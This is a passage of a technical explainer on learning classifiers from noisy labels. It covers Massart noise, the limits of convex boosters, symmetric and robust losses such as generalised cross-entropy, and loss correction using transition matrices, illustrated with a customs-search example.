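| Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019 | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10 trillion |
| Sitan Chen and colleagues, 2020 | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |
| Two independent papers, 2025 | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |

The older algorithms need so many examples partly because they examine small regions separately, each containing only a few travellers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid this with the Perspectron, which makes the same updates as the learner for random flips but divides each one by |w·x| + γ. Travellers near the boundary then count about as much as distant ones, and the penalty is close to a count of disagreements. In the example, the bad weights now have a penalty of about +0.14, and the target has about −0.02. Diakonikolas and Zarifis independently found nearly the same method, which divides by the larger of |w·x| and a fixed fraction of γ. Both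 methods output a single half-space instead of a list.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also improved the guarantee for cases where errors become rarer away from the boundary, as one might expect if borderline cases are the hardest to judge. If the official knows how the limit on the flip rate falls with distance from the boundary, an efficient learner can achieve an error rate within ε of the average limit, instead of the highest one, using about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples.

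Fast learners can also get close to OPT if the inputs follow a suitable distribution. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes polynomial-time methods that do this when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. But an official usually can't be sure that travellers' attributes follow such a distribution.

*Testable learning* deals with this by having the learner check the data first. The learner may refuse to output a rule, but not when the inputs really have the assumed distribution. If it outputs a rule, the guarantee holds whatever the true distribution is. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives such a method for half-spaces with any threshold, where the assumed distribution is Gaussian. The number of examples it needs grows quasi-polynomially, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an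 exponential.

### What noisy labels cannot reveal

An official who knows only that every flip rate is below 1/2 can find the best yes-or-no answer for each kind of traveller. Other decisions require the rates themselves. Suppose the official wants to search everybody with at least a 10% chance of smuggling. Menon and colleagues proved that the true probability exceeds a threshold t exactly when the probability of a "smuggler" label exceeds

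t + η(x)(1 − 2t)

Unless the decision threshold t is 1/2, the right decision can depend on the flip rate. Suppose 30% of one kind of traveller are labelled "smuggler". If the flip rate is 20%, a sixth of them are smugglers and the official should search them all. If it is 30%, none of them are smugglers and the official should search none.

Ranking travellers is easier. If labelling errors are most common where the truth is least certain, and become rarer as it gets clearer in either direction, then the kinds of traveller with a larger share of "smuggler" labels also contain a larger share of smugglers. An official with time to search only 50 people a day could choose the right ones without knowing any flip rate.

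If the flip rate also depends on whether the traveller is guilty, even the yes-or-no answer can change. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two flip rates for each input to add up to less than 1. This makes every label at least somewhat informative, but it isn't enough for the official to ignore the noise. If searches miss 90% of smugglers and never accuse an innocent person, the rates add up to 0.9, but flagging nobody still gives the fewest disagreements with the labels.

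The official can't work out the flip rates from the labels if searchers check each traveller only once. If 30% of one kind of traveller are labelled "smuggler", the three explanations below fit equally well. The official could distinguish them only if searchers checked the same person more than once and made independent errors.

| | A sixth are smugglers, 20% of labels flip | None are smugglers, 30% of labels flip | Half are smugglers, searches catch 52% and accuse 8% of the innocent |
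|---|---|---|---|
| One search says "smuggler" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two out of two do | 14% | 9% | 14% |
| Three out of three do | 9.2% | 2.7% | 7.1% |

A second search rules out one of these explanations, and a third separates the other two. In general, three independent searches are enough for yes-or-no labels, because there are three unknowns: the share of smugglers and the two flip rates. (The official also has to assume that the flip rates add up to less than 1, or the roles of "smuggler" and "innocent" could be swapped.)

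*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) finds that C classes generally require 2C − 1 labels per example, which is 19 labels for ten classes and 1,999 for a thousand. It contrasts this with an earlier result that three labels are enough for any number of classes if they come from three labellers whose errors don't completely blur the classes together. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) also found that learning how errors vary from example to example generally takes more than one label for each.

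Most real datasets have only one label per example, so practical methods add assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues borrow labels from similar examples, which assumes that similar examples have similar errors. *MIND* (2026) assumes that the input determines which of a few hidden error patterns applies. Each pattern has its own *transition matrix*, a table showing how likely each true class is to receive each label. The method can recover these tables if, among other conditions, the correct label dominates in each one. The correct label doesn't dominate among the violinists, because 60% of their labels are wrong. An official assuming otherwise would conclude that violinists are innocent and that 40% of their searches went wrong, and the labels would fit this conclusion perfectly.

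## Which training losses survive random label flips?

Random flips don't change how a learner ranks rules when it counts disagreements. But neural networks and most other practical classifiers learn by adjusting their weights in small steps. A small step usually changes none of a rule's answers, so the count stays the same and can't guide the next step. Finding the rule with the lowest count is also computationally hard in general. Training therefore minimises a *surrogate loss*, a smooth or convex penalty used in place of the count.

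Suppose a rule gives each traveller a score and flags everyone whose score is positive. Let the label be +1 for a smuggler and −1 for an innocent person, and let z be the score times the label. Then z is positive when the score and label have the same sign, and large when the score is also far from zero. The exponential loss e^(−z), the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) are common surrogates for the error rate. All three are convex, and with clean labels a low enough value of any of them implies few errors.

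A false label replaces z with −z. When the label is false, confidence doesn't affect the error count, but it greatly affects the exponential loss. If a rule rightly gives a smuggler a score of 5, the exponential loss is 0.007 with the true label and 148 with a false one. At a noise rate of 10%, the average loss is about 14.8, compared with 0.6 for a score of 1. Noise therefore favours rules with modest scores under this loss, and when the same few weights determine everybody's score, holding one traveller's score down can change the answers for others.

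### Four examples that defeat boosting

AdaBoost, a boosting method, builds a weighted vote of simple rules, adjusting one weight at a time to reduce the exponential loss. Experimenters found that it often did badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that the exponential loss puts too much weight on mislabelled examples, and some later methods used losses that put less weight on them. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010; first presented in 2008) proved that no loss of the same general type can solve the problem.

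Long and Servedio's theorem covers every *convex potential*, meaning a convex loss that has a continuous slope, never rises as z grows, falls at z = 0 and approaches zero for large z. The exponential and logistic losses are examples. For any convex potential and any noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a data set that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, with a margin. But if its labels are randomly flipped at that rate, minimising the loss gives a rule that misclassifies half of the examples.

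The data set has only four examples, say four travellers who are all smugglers. Their two measurements are (1, 0) for one traveller, (γ, −γ) for two and (γ, 5γ) for the last, where γ is a small positive number. A rule that uses only the first measurement classifies all four correctly. For the exponential loss and a noise rate of 10%, γ = 0.05 is small enough to cause the failure.

With clean labels, increasing the first weight drives the loss towards zero. With noisy labels, the false labels for the traveller at (1, 0) prevent this, because a first weight of 100 would give each of them a loss of e^100. If the second weight is zero, the best first weight is about 1.28, which gives the other three travellers scores of only 0.06. Increasing the second weight then reduces the loss, because it raises the score of the traveller at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the scores of the two at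 (γ, −γ).

| Weights | Loss at (1, 0) | Loss at each (γ, −γ) | Loss at (γ, 5γ) | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.28, 0), all correct | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| (1.27, 2.01), the minimum | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

At the minimum, the two travellers at (γ, −γ) both score −0.04, so the rule clears them. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses exact averages over all possible flips.

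Stopping training early doesn't help either. Long and Servedio rotated the four points so that the first boosting step already reaches the bad minimum. They also ran three boosting methods on 100 larger data sets with 21 yes-or-no features and 10% of the labels flipped. A majority vote of the features classifies every clean example correctly, but the average training errors were 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

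### Is the loss to blame?

Many later papers interpret the theorem too broadly. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including a claim that every method with a convex surrogate is "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". The theorem doesn't support that claim, because it covers only rules that compute every score from one weighted sum.

If the learner could instead choose a separate score for each of the four kinds of example, the exponential loss would be lowest with the same score for all four, ½ ln((1 − η)/η), which is 1.10 at a noise rate η of 10%. Every answer would then be right. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved more generally that if the learner can choose any function of the input, every loss that leads to the best answers on clean data also does so under random flips. Mansour, Nock and Williamson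 (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, therefore blame the restriction to linear separators, not the loss or the boosting algorithm.

Long and Servedio had already noted that a learner with unrestricted scores can give every error the same loss by being equally unsure about every example. They also pointed to boosting methods that tolerate random flips by dividing the examples into bins during training. Another option is to give up convexity, as Yoav Freund's BrownBoost does. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support the claim that BrownBoost tolerates noise.

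So a convex loss is safe with a rich enough class, but learning with a rich class takes more examples. That makes it useful to know which losses are safe for every class.

### Losses that add up to a constant

The error count is safe because it satisfies a simple condition. Whatever a rule answers, it is wrong under exactly one of the two labels, so its losses under the two labels add up to 1. In *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011), Naresh Manwani and P. S. Sastry analysed the error count under random flips, and Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, extended the result to any loss L with

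L(score, +1) + L(score, −1) = C

for every score, where C is a constant. Such a loss is *symmetric*. Let R be a rule's average loss on true labels. On a flipped label, the rule's loss is C minus its loss on the true one, so the average loss on noisy labels is

(1 − η)R + η(C − R) = (1 − 2η)R + ηC

This is the same straight line as for the error count, where C = 1 and R is the error d. Random flips at a rate below 1/2 therefore don't change how the rules in any class rank by average loss.

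The common convex losses fail the test, as adding up the two losses at a score of 0 and a score of 3 shows:

| Loss | Sum at score 0 | Sum at score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 20.1 |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 3.10 |
| Hinge | 2 | 4 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^z) | 1 | 1 |

The sigmoid loss is robust to random label flips because it is a smoothed version of the error count, but it isn't convex, so training can end at weights that are only locally optimal.

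Ghosh and colleagues also considered Massart noise, where each label's chance of being flipped is at most η_b. If the best rule in the class has an average clean loss of r, the rule that minimises a symmetric loss on the noisy labels has a clean loss of at most r/(1 − 2η_b). At η_b = 0.4 the bound is 5r, so the guarantee is useful only when some rule in the class fits the clean labels closely.

Symmetric losses tolerate random label flips, but some losses that aren't symmetric do too. Manwani and Sastry showed that the squared loss (1 − z)² is one example, at least for linear classifiers. The best weights under this loss are proportional to the average product of label and input, after a correction that depends only on the inputs. Flipping labels at random with probability η < 1/2 multiplies that average by 1 − 2η, which shrinks all the weights by the same factor and doesn't change any predictions.

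### The unhinged loss

A convex symmetric loss has to be a straight line. If L(z) + L(−z) = C, then L(−z) = C − L(z), which is concave because L is convex. But L(−z) is also convex, since it is the mirror image of L(z), and only a straight line is both. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the line 1 − z and called it the *unhinged loss*, because it is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), without the cutoff at zero.

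The unhinged loss isn't a convex potential, because it falls below zero without limit. A confident answer gets a large negative loss when the label is true, which offsets the large positive loss when the label is false. The loss has a minimum only if the size of the weights is limited. The best weights then point in the direction of the average of all inputs, each multiplied by its label. For the four smugglers above, that direction is (1.15, 0.15), which gives all four positive scores. Random flips shorten the average without changing its direction, so the answers stay right at any noise rate below 1/2.

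But a loss that tolerates noise only does as well as it would with clean labels, which may be poor. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a case where the unhinged loss does no better than chance on clean data. All the examples are positive, with a quarter at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). The learned rule scores each example by its dot product with the average example. For γ = 0.05, the average is (0.288, 0.200), so the examples at (γ, −2γ) score 0.05 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.200, or about −0.006. The rule therefore gets half of the examples wrong, although the sign of the first coordinate alone would classify them all correctly.

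The failure occurs because the loss is a straight line, so raising the score of an example that is already classified correctly reduces the loss as much as raising the score of a misclassified one. The same problem affects a boosting method with a tight limit on its total weight, which Long and Servedio had studied in 2010. The limit keeps all scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line. Long and Servedio's examples for that case would make the method fail even with clean labels.

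The unhinged loss often works reasonably well on natural data, as Long and Servedio acknowledged. Training with it produces a classifier that compares an input with the average of each class. This method is crude but sensible, and it fails badly only when the data has an awkward shape.

### More than two classes

A neural network that chooses among K classes gives each class a probability, and these add up to 1. Let u be the probability it gives to the label shown. The standard loss is *cross-entropy*, −ln u. Another is the *absolute error*, 2 − 2u, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and an answer that gives the label shown probability 1 and every other class 0.

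Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the symmetry condition to this setting. A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the network's probabilities. Suppose that a label is wrong with probability η and that every wrong class is equally likely. The losses for the wrong classes add up to C − R on average, so the noisy loss is

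(1 − η)R + (η/(K − 1))(C − R) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))R + ηC/(K − 1)

Label noise does not change the order of the rules as long as the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, compared with 50% for two, because the false labels are spread evenly over nine classes. At a noise rate of 80%, the true class still gets 20% of the labels and each wrong class gets only 8.9%.

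For three classes, the losses add up as follows:

| Network's probabilities | Absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 3.30 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 9.23 |

The absolute error, summed over all K classes, is always 2K − 2, so it is symmetric, but cross-entropy has no constant sum and no upper limit. Cross-entropy can still lead to the right answers. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) explains that, with unlimited data and a flexible network, it is lowest when the network predicts the probabilities of the noisy labels. At 40% noise with ten classes, these are 60% for the true class and 4.4% for each of the others, so the most likely class is still the right one. Absolute error is lowest when the network gives the most common label a probability of 100%, so it discards information about how common the other labels are, which matters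 to anyone who needs probabilities and not just answers.

In practice, networks trained with cross-entropy lose much more accuracy from label flips than those trained with absolute error. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). With 60% of the training labels flipped at random, accuracy on correctly labelled MNIST test images was 58.9% with cross-entropy and 98.0% with absolute error. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 30.8% and 53.3%.

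### Why robust losses learn slowly

Absolute error also fails on harder problems, even without label flips. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained a network with each loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% test accuracy after seven passes through the data, while absolute error never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes.

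The difference comes from the slope of each loss. With a softmax output layer, one training step raises the score of the label shown by an amount proportional to 1 − u under cross-entropy and to u(1 − u) under half the absolute error, where u is the probability the network gives that label. A new network with 100 classes starts with u near 0.01, so its first step is about a hundred times smaller under half the absolute error than under cross-entropy.

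Zhang and Sabuncu's *generalised cross-entropy* is a compromise between the two:

(1 − u^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − u^q)/q, where u is the probability the model assigns to the given label. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. The gradient step on the label's logit is proportional to u^q(1 − u). Zhang and Sabuncu mostly used q = 0.7.

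| Probability given to the label shown | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Half the absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Once the network has learned something, it usually gives a false label a low probability, so small steps in the upper rows limit the damage. But it also gives a low probability to a correct label it hasn't learned yet. Any loss that depends only on u and limits the damage from false labels will therefore also slow learning from these correct ones.

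Generalised cross-entropy is only approximately symmetric. Zhang and Sabuncu proved that the network that minimises it on noisy labels has a loss on clean labels within η(K^(1−q) − 1)/(q(K − 1 − ηK)) of the lowest possible. For ten classes and q = 0.7, this bound is 0.11 at 40% noise and 1.14 at 80%. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability also has a loss of about 1.14, so the bound is almost useless at 80% noise.

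The experiments were more encouraging than that bound. These are test accuracies from a standard network, ResNet-34, at the point in training where accuracy on held-out noisy data was highest:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% random flips | CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional | CIFAR-100, 40% random flips | CIFAR-100, 80% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 18.1% |
| Absolute error | 67.0% | 45.5% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
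| Generalised, q = 0.7 | 87.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% | 29.2% |

Under class-conditional flips, such as relabelling 40% of cats as dogs and 40% of dogs as cats, generalised cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suggested that the network becomes confident in false labels when the confused classes look alike, which removes the signal the loss relies on. A truncated version of the loss, which once training is under way ignores examples whose label the network gives a probability below 0.5, raised accuracy to 82.3%.

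### Losses since then

Newer losses try to keep the robustness while avoiding slow early training. Many rely on a weaker condition than symmetry. Noise gives each input a mixture of labels, and a loss is *asymmetric* if the answer that minimises its average over the mixture is always the most common label. An asymmetric loss only has to keep the best answer in first place, rather than preserve the order of all the rules as a symmetric loss does, which leaves more freedom to choose a loss that trains quickly.

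*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) builds two such losses, BEF and BQF, from two parts. The first part subtracts the losses for the other classes from the loss for the given label. The second compares the given label with each other class in turn, using only the probabilities of those two classes. It increases the loss if the network starts to fit a false label while the probabilities of unrelated classes rise.

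Hu and Ma compared them with 15 other losses. On CIFAR-100 the results included these, where ANL and JAL are two of the strongest earlier losses and CIFAR-100N has labels with natural mistakes by human annotators:

| Loss | Clean | 40% random flips | 80% random flips | 40% class-conditional | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4% | 40.0% | 7.8% | 41.8% | 49.7% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.6% | 57.5% | 20.8% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
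| ANL | 70.4% | 61.8% | 28.3% | 45.5% | 56.8% |
| JAL | 70.7% | 64.4% | 22.9% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| BQF | 71.5% | 64.6% | 29.8% | 60.3% | 59.8% |

Generalised cross-entropy loses seven points on clean labels, and BQF loses none. The largest gain over generalised cross-entropy, 18 points, is on class-conditional noise. (The figures aren't comparable with those from 2018, since the training procedures differ.)

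The gains are smaller on large collections with natural errors. On Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs in 14 categories, cross-entropy reached 68.0%, generalised cross-entropy 69.1% and BEF 70.0%. On a 50-class portion of WebVision, a set of images gathered from the web, the same losses reached 65.5%, 69.9% and 72.2%.

Hu and Ma also found that robust losses can fail late in training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with generalised cross-entropy rose quickly and then stalled or fell under several kinds of noise, as the network fitted more of the false labels.

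The symmetry condition doesn't prevent a network from memorizing false labels, even with absolute error, because it concerns averages over all possible examples and flips. In a training set, each image typically has one label. A network that reproduces every label, including the false ones, has an absolute error of zero on that set, while the target's is about 2η. Ghosh and colleagues proved a guarantee for finite samples, but it requires a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the sample. A network that can fit any labelling of its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as the set.

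## How is a network trained when the flip rates are known or estimated?

Symmetric losses need no information about the noise, but they can be slow to train. They also preserve the ranking of rules in every class of rules only if all labels flip at the same rate. An official who knows how often the searches give the wrong label can instead correct an ordinary loss, which also works for class-conditional noise. Let η₊ be the probability that a smuggler is labelled "innocent", and η₋ the probability that an innocent traveller is labelled "smuggler".

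### Two equations

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a corrected loss whose average over the flips equals the clean loss. For a given score, let ℓ₊ be the ordinary loss if the traveller is a smuggler and ℓ₋ the loss if the traveller is innocent. Let c₊ and c₋ be the corrected losses to charge when the label reads "smuggler" or "innocent". A smuggler gets the right label with probability 1 − η₊, and an innocent person with probability 1 − η₋, so the averages come out right if

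(1 − η₊)c₊ + η₊c₋ = ℓ₊

η₋c₊ + (1 − η₋)c₋ = ℓ₋

Solving the equations gives

c₊ = ((1 − η₋)ℓ₊ − η₊ℓ₋) / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

c₋ = ((1 − η₊)ℓ₋ − η₋ℓ₊) / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

The two flip rates have to add up to less than 1.

Suppose a network gives a traveller a 90% probability of being a smuggler. Cross-entropy is then about 0.1 if that is right and 2.3 if the traveller is innocent. The corrected losses depend on the flip rates:

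| Smugglers missed (η₊) | Innocent people accused (η₋) | Loss if the label is "smuggler" | Loss if the label is "innocent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.63 | 3.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −4.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −19.7 | 2.3 |

In the second row, the average loss for a true smuggler is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03 = 0.1, the same as with clean labels. Every other row also averages to 0.1 for a smuggler and 2.3 for an innocent person. Because this holds for every score, the correction preserves the ranking of the rules in any class, for any starting loss.

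The last row describes errors in one direction only, which are common when people tag documents or pictures because taggers forget many tags that apply and seldom add one that doesn't. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats such errors as a special case of class-conditional noise.

### The link with statistical queries

If both rates equal η, the corrected loss is the loss for the label shown, minus η(ℓ₊ + ℓ₋), all divided by 1 − 2η. Kearns's formula for statistical queries is the same, but with a yes-or-no property in place of the loss.

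To see this, count 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't. Where the label makes a difference, the property holds for exactly one of the two labels, so the two counts add up to 1. Elsewhere they add up to 2 or 0. On average the sum is p₁ + 2b, where p₁ is again the probability that the label matters and b the probability that it doesn't matter and the property holds. The corrected average is therefore

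P = (P_noisy − η(p₁ + 2b)) / (1 − 2η)

which is Kearns's formula with its terms rearranged. van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, accordingly call the method "implicit" in Kearns's work.

The calculation also gives another reason why symmetric losses tolerate equal flip rates. For these losses, ℓ₊ + ℓ₋ is constant, so the correction only shifts and rescales the loss, and skipping it leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged.

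The gap between c₋ and c₊ is the gap between ℓ₋ and ℓ₊ divided by 1 − η₊ − η₋. In the table it grows from 2.2 with clean labels to 3.7 with 20% flips each way and 11 with 40%. As before, a larger gap makes the loss vary more with the noisy label, and averaging out that variation takes more examples. For the error count with 40% flips each way, van Rooyen and Williamson's guarantee requires nine times as many examples as with clean labels, while their lower bound on the number any learner needs is five times as high.

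### Losses below zero

For the logistic loss, the correction has a simple form. With z the score times the label, as before, the corrected loss is

ln(1 + e^(−z)) − (η/(1 − 2η))z

The extra term is a straight line with slope η/(1 − 2η), so the loss stays convex. The hinge loss does not stay convex with the same correction, as Guillaume Stempfel and Liva Ralaivola showed in 2009. The slope is the multiplier that Bylander used to correct the Perceptron's updates, and it has the same effect on the weights.

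The line also makes the loss fall without limit as z grows. That does little harm when a few weights determine every score, because raising z for travellers with true labels lowers it for similar travellers with false ones. A large network can avoid this conflict by fitting each label separately. At η = 0.2, a network that gives every label shown a probability of 0.9999 has an average corrected loss of about −3.1, and raising the probability to 0.999999 lowers the loss to about −4.6. A network that confidently predicted the true labels would average about zero on the same training set, so training favours memorising the labels shown.

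The average corrected loss on new travellers still equals the average clean loss, which is never negative. But as with symmetric losses, the finite-sample guarantee is useless for a network that can fit any labels on its training set.

One way to keep the loss from going negative is to multiply it by a nonnegative weight. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) weights each example by the clean probability of its label divided by the noisy probability. If 20% of labels are flipped and a traveller is certainly a smuggler, the label "smuggler" has a clean probability of 1 and a noisy probability of 0.8, so its weight is 1.25. The label "innocent" has a clean probability of 0, so its weight is zero. This works with any loss, but the learner must first estimate the noisy probabilities well, and a network that has memorised the labels estimates them badly.

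### Making some disagreements cost more

Applying the correction to the error count gives a way to handle uneven flip rates without negative numbers. Up to a common factor, a disagreement with a "smuggler" label should have weight 1 + η₊ − η₋, and a disagreement with an "innocent" label should have weight 1 − η₊ + η₋.

In the earlier example, searches miss 90% of smugglers and never accuse an innocent person. If the smugglers are exactly the tenth of travellers who carry violin cases, "flag nobody" disagrees with 1% of the labels and "flag violinists" with 9%, so a plain count of disagreements favours flagging nobody. The new costs are 1.9 for missing a traveller labelled a smuggler and 0.1 for flagging one labelled innocent. With these costs, "flag nobody" scores 0.019 and "flag violinists" 0.009, so the correct rule has the lower score.

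Natarajan and colleagues proved that the same weighting works with convex losses, including the hinge loss. The weighting depends on a single number, the relative weight of the two disagreements. They tuned this number for accuracy on held-out data whose labels were also noisy, which in the violin example would lead back to "flag nobody".

There is one standard of success for which the official needs no rates at all. It is the *balanced error*, the average of the share of smugglers missed and the share of innocent people accused. Suppose a fraction π₁ of the people labelled "smuggler" are innocent, and a fraction π₀ of those labelled "innocent" are smugglers. Measured against the labels, the two shares add up to

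(1 − π₀ − π₁) × (their true sum) + π₀ + π₁

This is also a straight line, so it preserves the ranking of the rules if π₀ + π₁ is below 1. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, report a proof that no other measure built from these two shares has this property whatever the noise. The drawback is that where 1% of travellers smuggle, the balanced error counts missing every smuggler as just as bad as accusing every innocent traveller.

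*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the flip rates as the main practical obstacle to using corrected losses. Its method doesn't need the rates. It takes the loss on each example and subtracts the loss on a randomly chosen input paired with the label of another randomly chosen example. Under class-conditional noise, the average of this difference equals its average under clean labels multiplied by 1 − η₊ − η₋.

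### Backward and forward correction

With K classes, the flip rates form a K × K transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets label j. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gave two ways of using T to train a network.

*Backward correction* extends the two equations to K equations. It multiplies the vector of losses for each possible label by the inverse of T. *Forward correction* keeps the loss function unchanged and applies T to the network's predictions. If the network gives the classes probabilities p₁ to p_K, and T is right, the observed label will be j with probability p₁T₁ⱼ + … + p_KT_Kⱼ. The forward loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the label that was observed.

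Suppose 40% of cats have the label "dog" and 40% of dogs have the label "cat". A network looks at a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1:

| Loss | If the label is "cat" | If the label is "dog" | Average over the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| Backward | −4.29 | 6.70 | 0.11 |
| Forward | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Backward correction has the stronger guarantee. If T has an inverse, its average over the noisy labels equals the clean loss for every network. Forward correction guarantees only that the same network minimizes both losses. The average forward loss is lowest when the predictions, after T is applied, match the probabilities of the noisy labels. If T has an inverse, only the true class probabilities do this, so the network must be flexible enough to express them.

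In exchange, the forward loss never goes below zero, so a network can gain only a little by memorising the noisy labels, whereas under backward correction the gain has no limit. With two classes and 40% of labels flipped, a network that is certain of every label it is given has a forward loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, against an average of 0.67 for one that is certain of the true labels.

Patrini and colleagues tested both methods on simulated flips between similar classes. On CIFAR-10 they flipped five of the ten classes, turning trucks into cars and exchanging cats and dogs, for example. On CIFAR-100 they flipped every class into a neighbour in its group of five, such as one aquatic mammal into the next. These are the test accuracies of their deepest networks, each trained once:

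| | CIFAR-10, 20% flips | CIFAR-10, 60% flips | CIFAR-100, 20% flips | CIFAR-100, 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0% | 53.6% | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| Backward, true T | 84.4% | 74.3% | 53.8% | 36.8% |
| Forward, true T | 89.9% | 87.6% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated T | 86.4% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated T | 90.1% | 77.6% | 64.2% | 15.9% |

With no added flips, cross-entropy reached 90.1% and 68.5%. Forward correction with the true T therefore lost almost no accuracy, even when most labels in a class were wrong. Backward correction has a stronger theoretical guarantee, but it did worse than no correction when only 20% of the labels were wrong. Patrini and colleagues thought this was because the inverse of T can combine losses with coefficients of very different sizes, which makes training harder.

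### Reading the rates off the labels

Real datasets don't come with a T, and the last two rows of the table depend on an estimate. Patrini and colleagues obtained it from *perfect examples*, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. If a photograph is certainly a cat, the probabilities of its possible labels are exactly the cat row of T. So the method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy.
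2. For each class, find an image to which the network gives that class's label an unusually high probability. Read the probabilities it gives all the labels for that image, and use them as the row of T.
3. Train again with the corrected loss.

With two classes, Liu and Tao showed that the probability of a noisy label given the input is never lower than the rate at which the other class is flipped to that label. The two are equal at inputs that certainly belong to the other class, so the flip rate can be estimated by finding the minimum of this probability over the inputs.

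Angluin and Laird had used the same idea for k-CNF formulas, estimating η from the examples that fail a clause of the target. Their more general algorithm E estimates η from the lowest disagreement rate in the class. This can't work for a network that memorises its training set, because the lowest disagreement rate there is zero. The perfect-example method needs a network that predicts how often each label occurs rather than fitting each individual label. The classical theory also had only one number to estimate, whereas T for CIFAR-100 has 9,900 independent entries, and there are only 500 training images per class.

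Patrini and colleagues blamed the high noise and the small number of images for the collapse at 60% flips on CIFAR-100, but better data would not have fixed the estimate. Suppose 60% of beavers have the label "dolphin" and only 40% of dolphins do, because the rest have the next label in the group. The image most likely to have the label "dolphin" is then a beaver, so the method uses the beaver row as the dolphin row. The same error affects all 100 classes in that experiment. Step 2 finds the right images only if no other class gets a label at a higher rate than the label's own class. On CIFAR-10 only cats and dogs break this condition, which fits the smaller loss there.

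### When the labels determine the rates

Perfect examples may not exist. Blanchard and colleagues studied the general question of when the noise can be determined from the labels, and applied their work to a problem where nobody can collect clean data. Some detectors for nuclear material respond to both neutrons and gamma rays, and physicists want to tell the two kinds of pulse apart. But the fission that emits neutrons also emits gamma rays, so nearly half of a "neutron" training sample may be gamma rays.

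Suppose 80% of the people labelled "smuggler" are nervous, and 20% of those labelled "innocent". These three accounts fit equally well:

| Nervous among smugglers | Nervous among innocent people | False labels in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | none |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

Blanchard and colleagues proved that only one account meets both of two conditions. The mislabelled shares of the two groups must add up to less than 1, and the two classes must be *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's. The account in the table's top row fails the second condition, because a quarter of its smugglers look exactly like a sample of innocent people, and only the account in the bottom row meets both.

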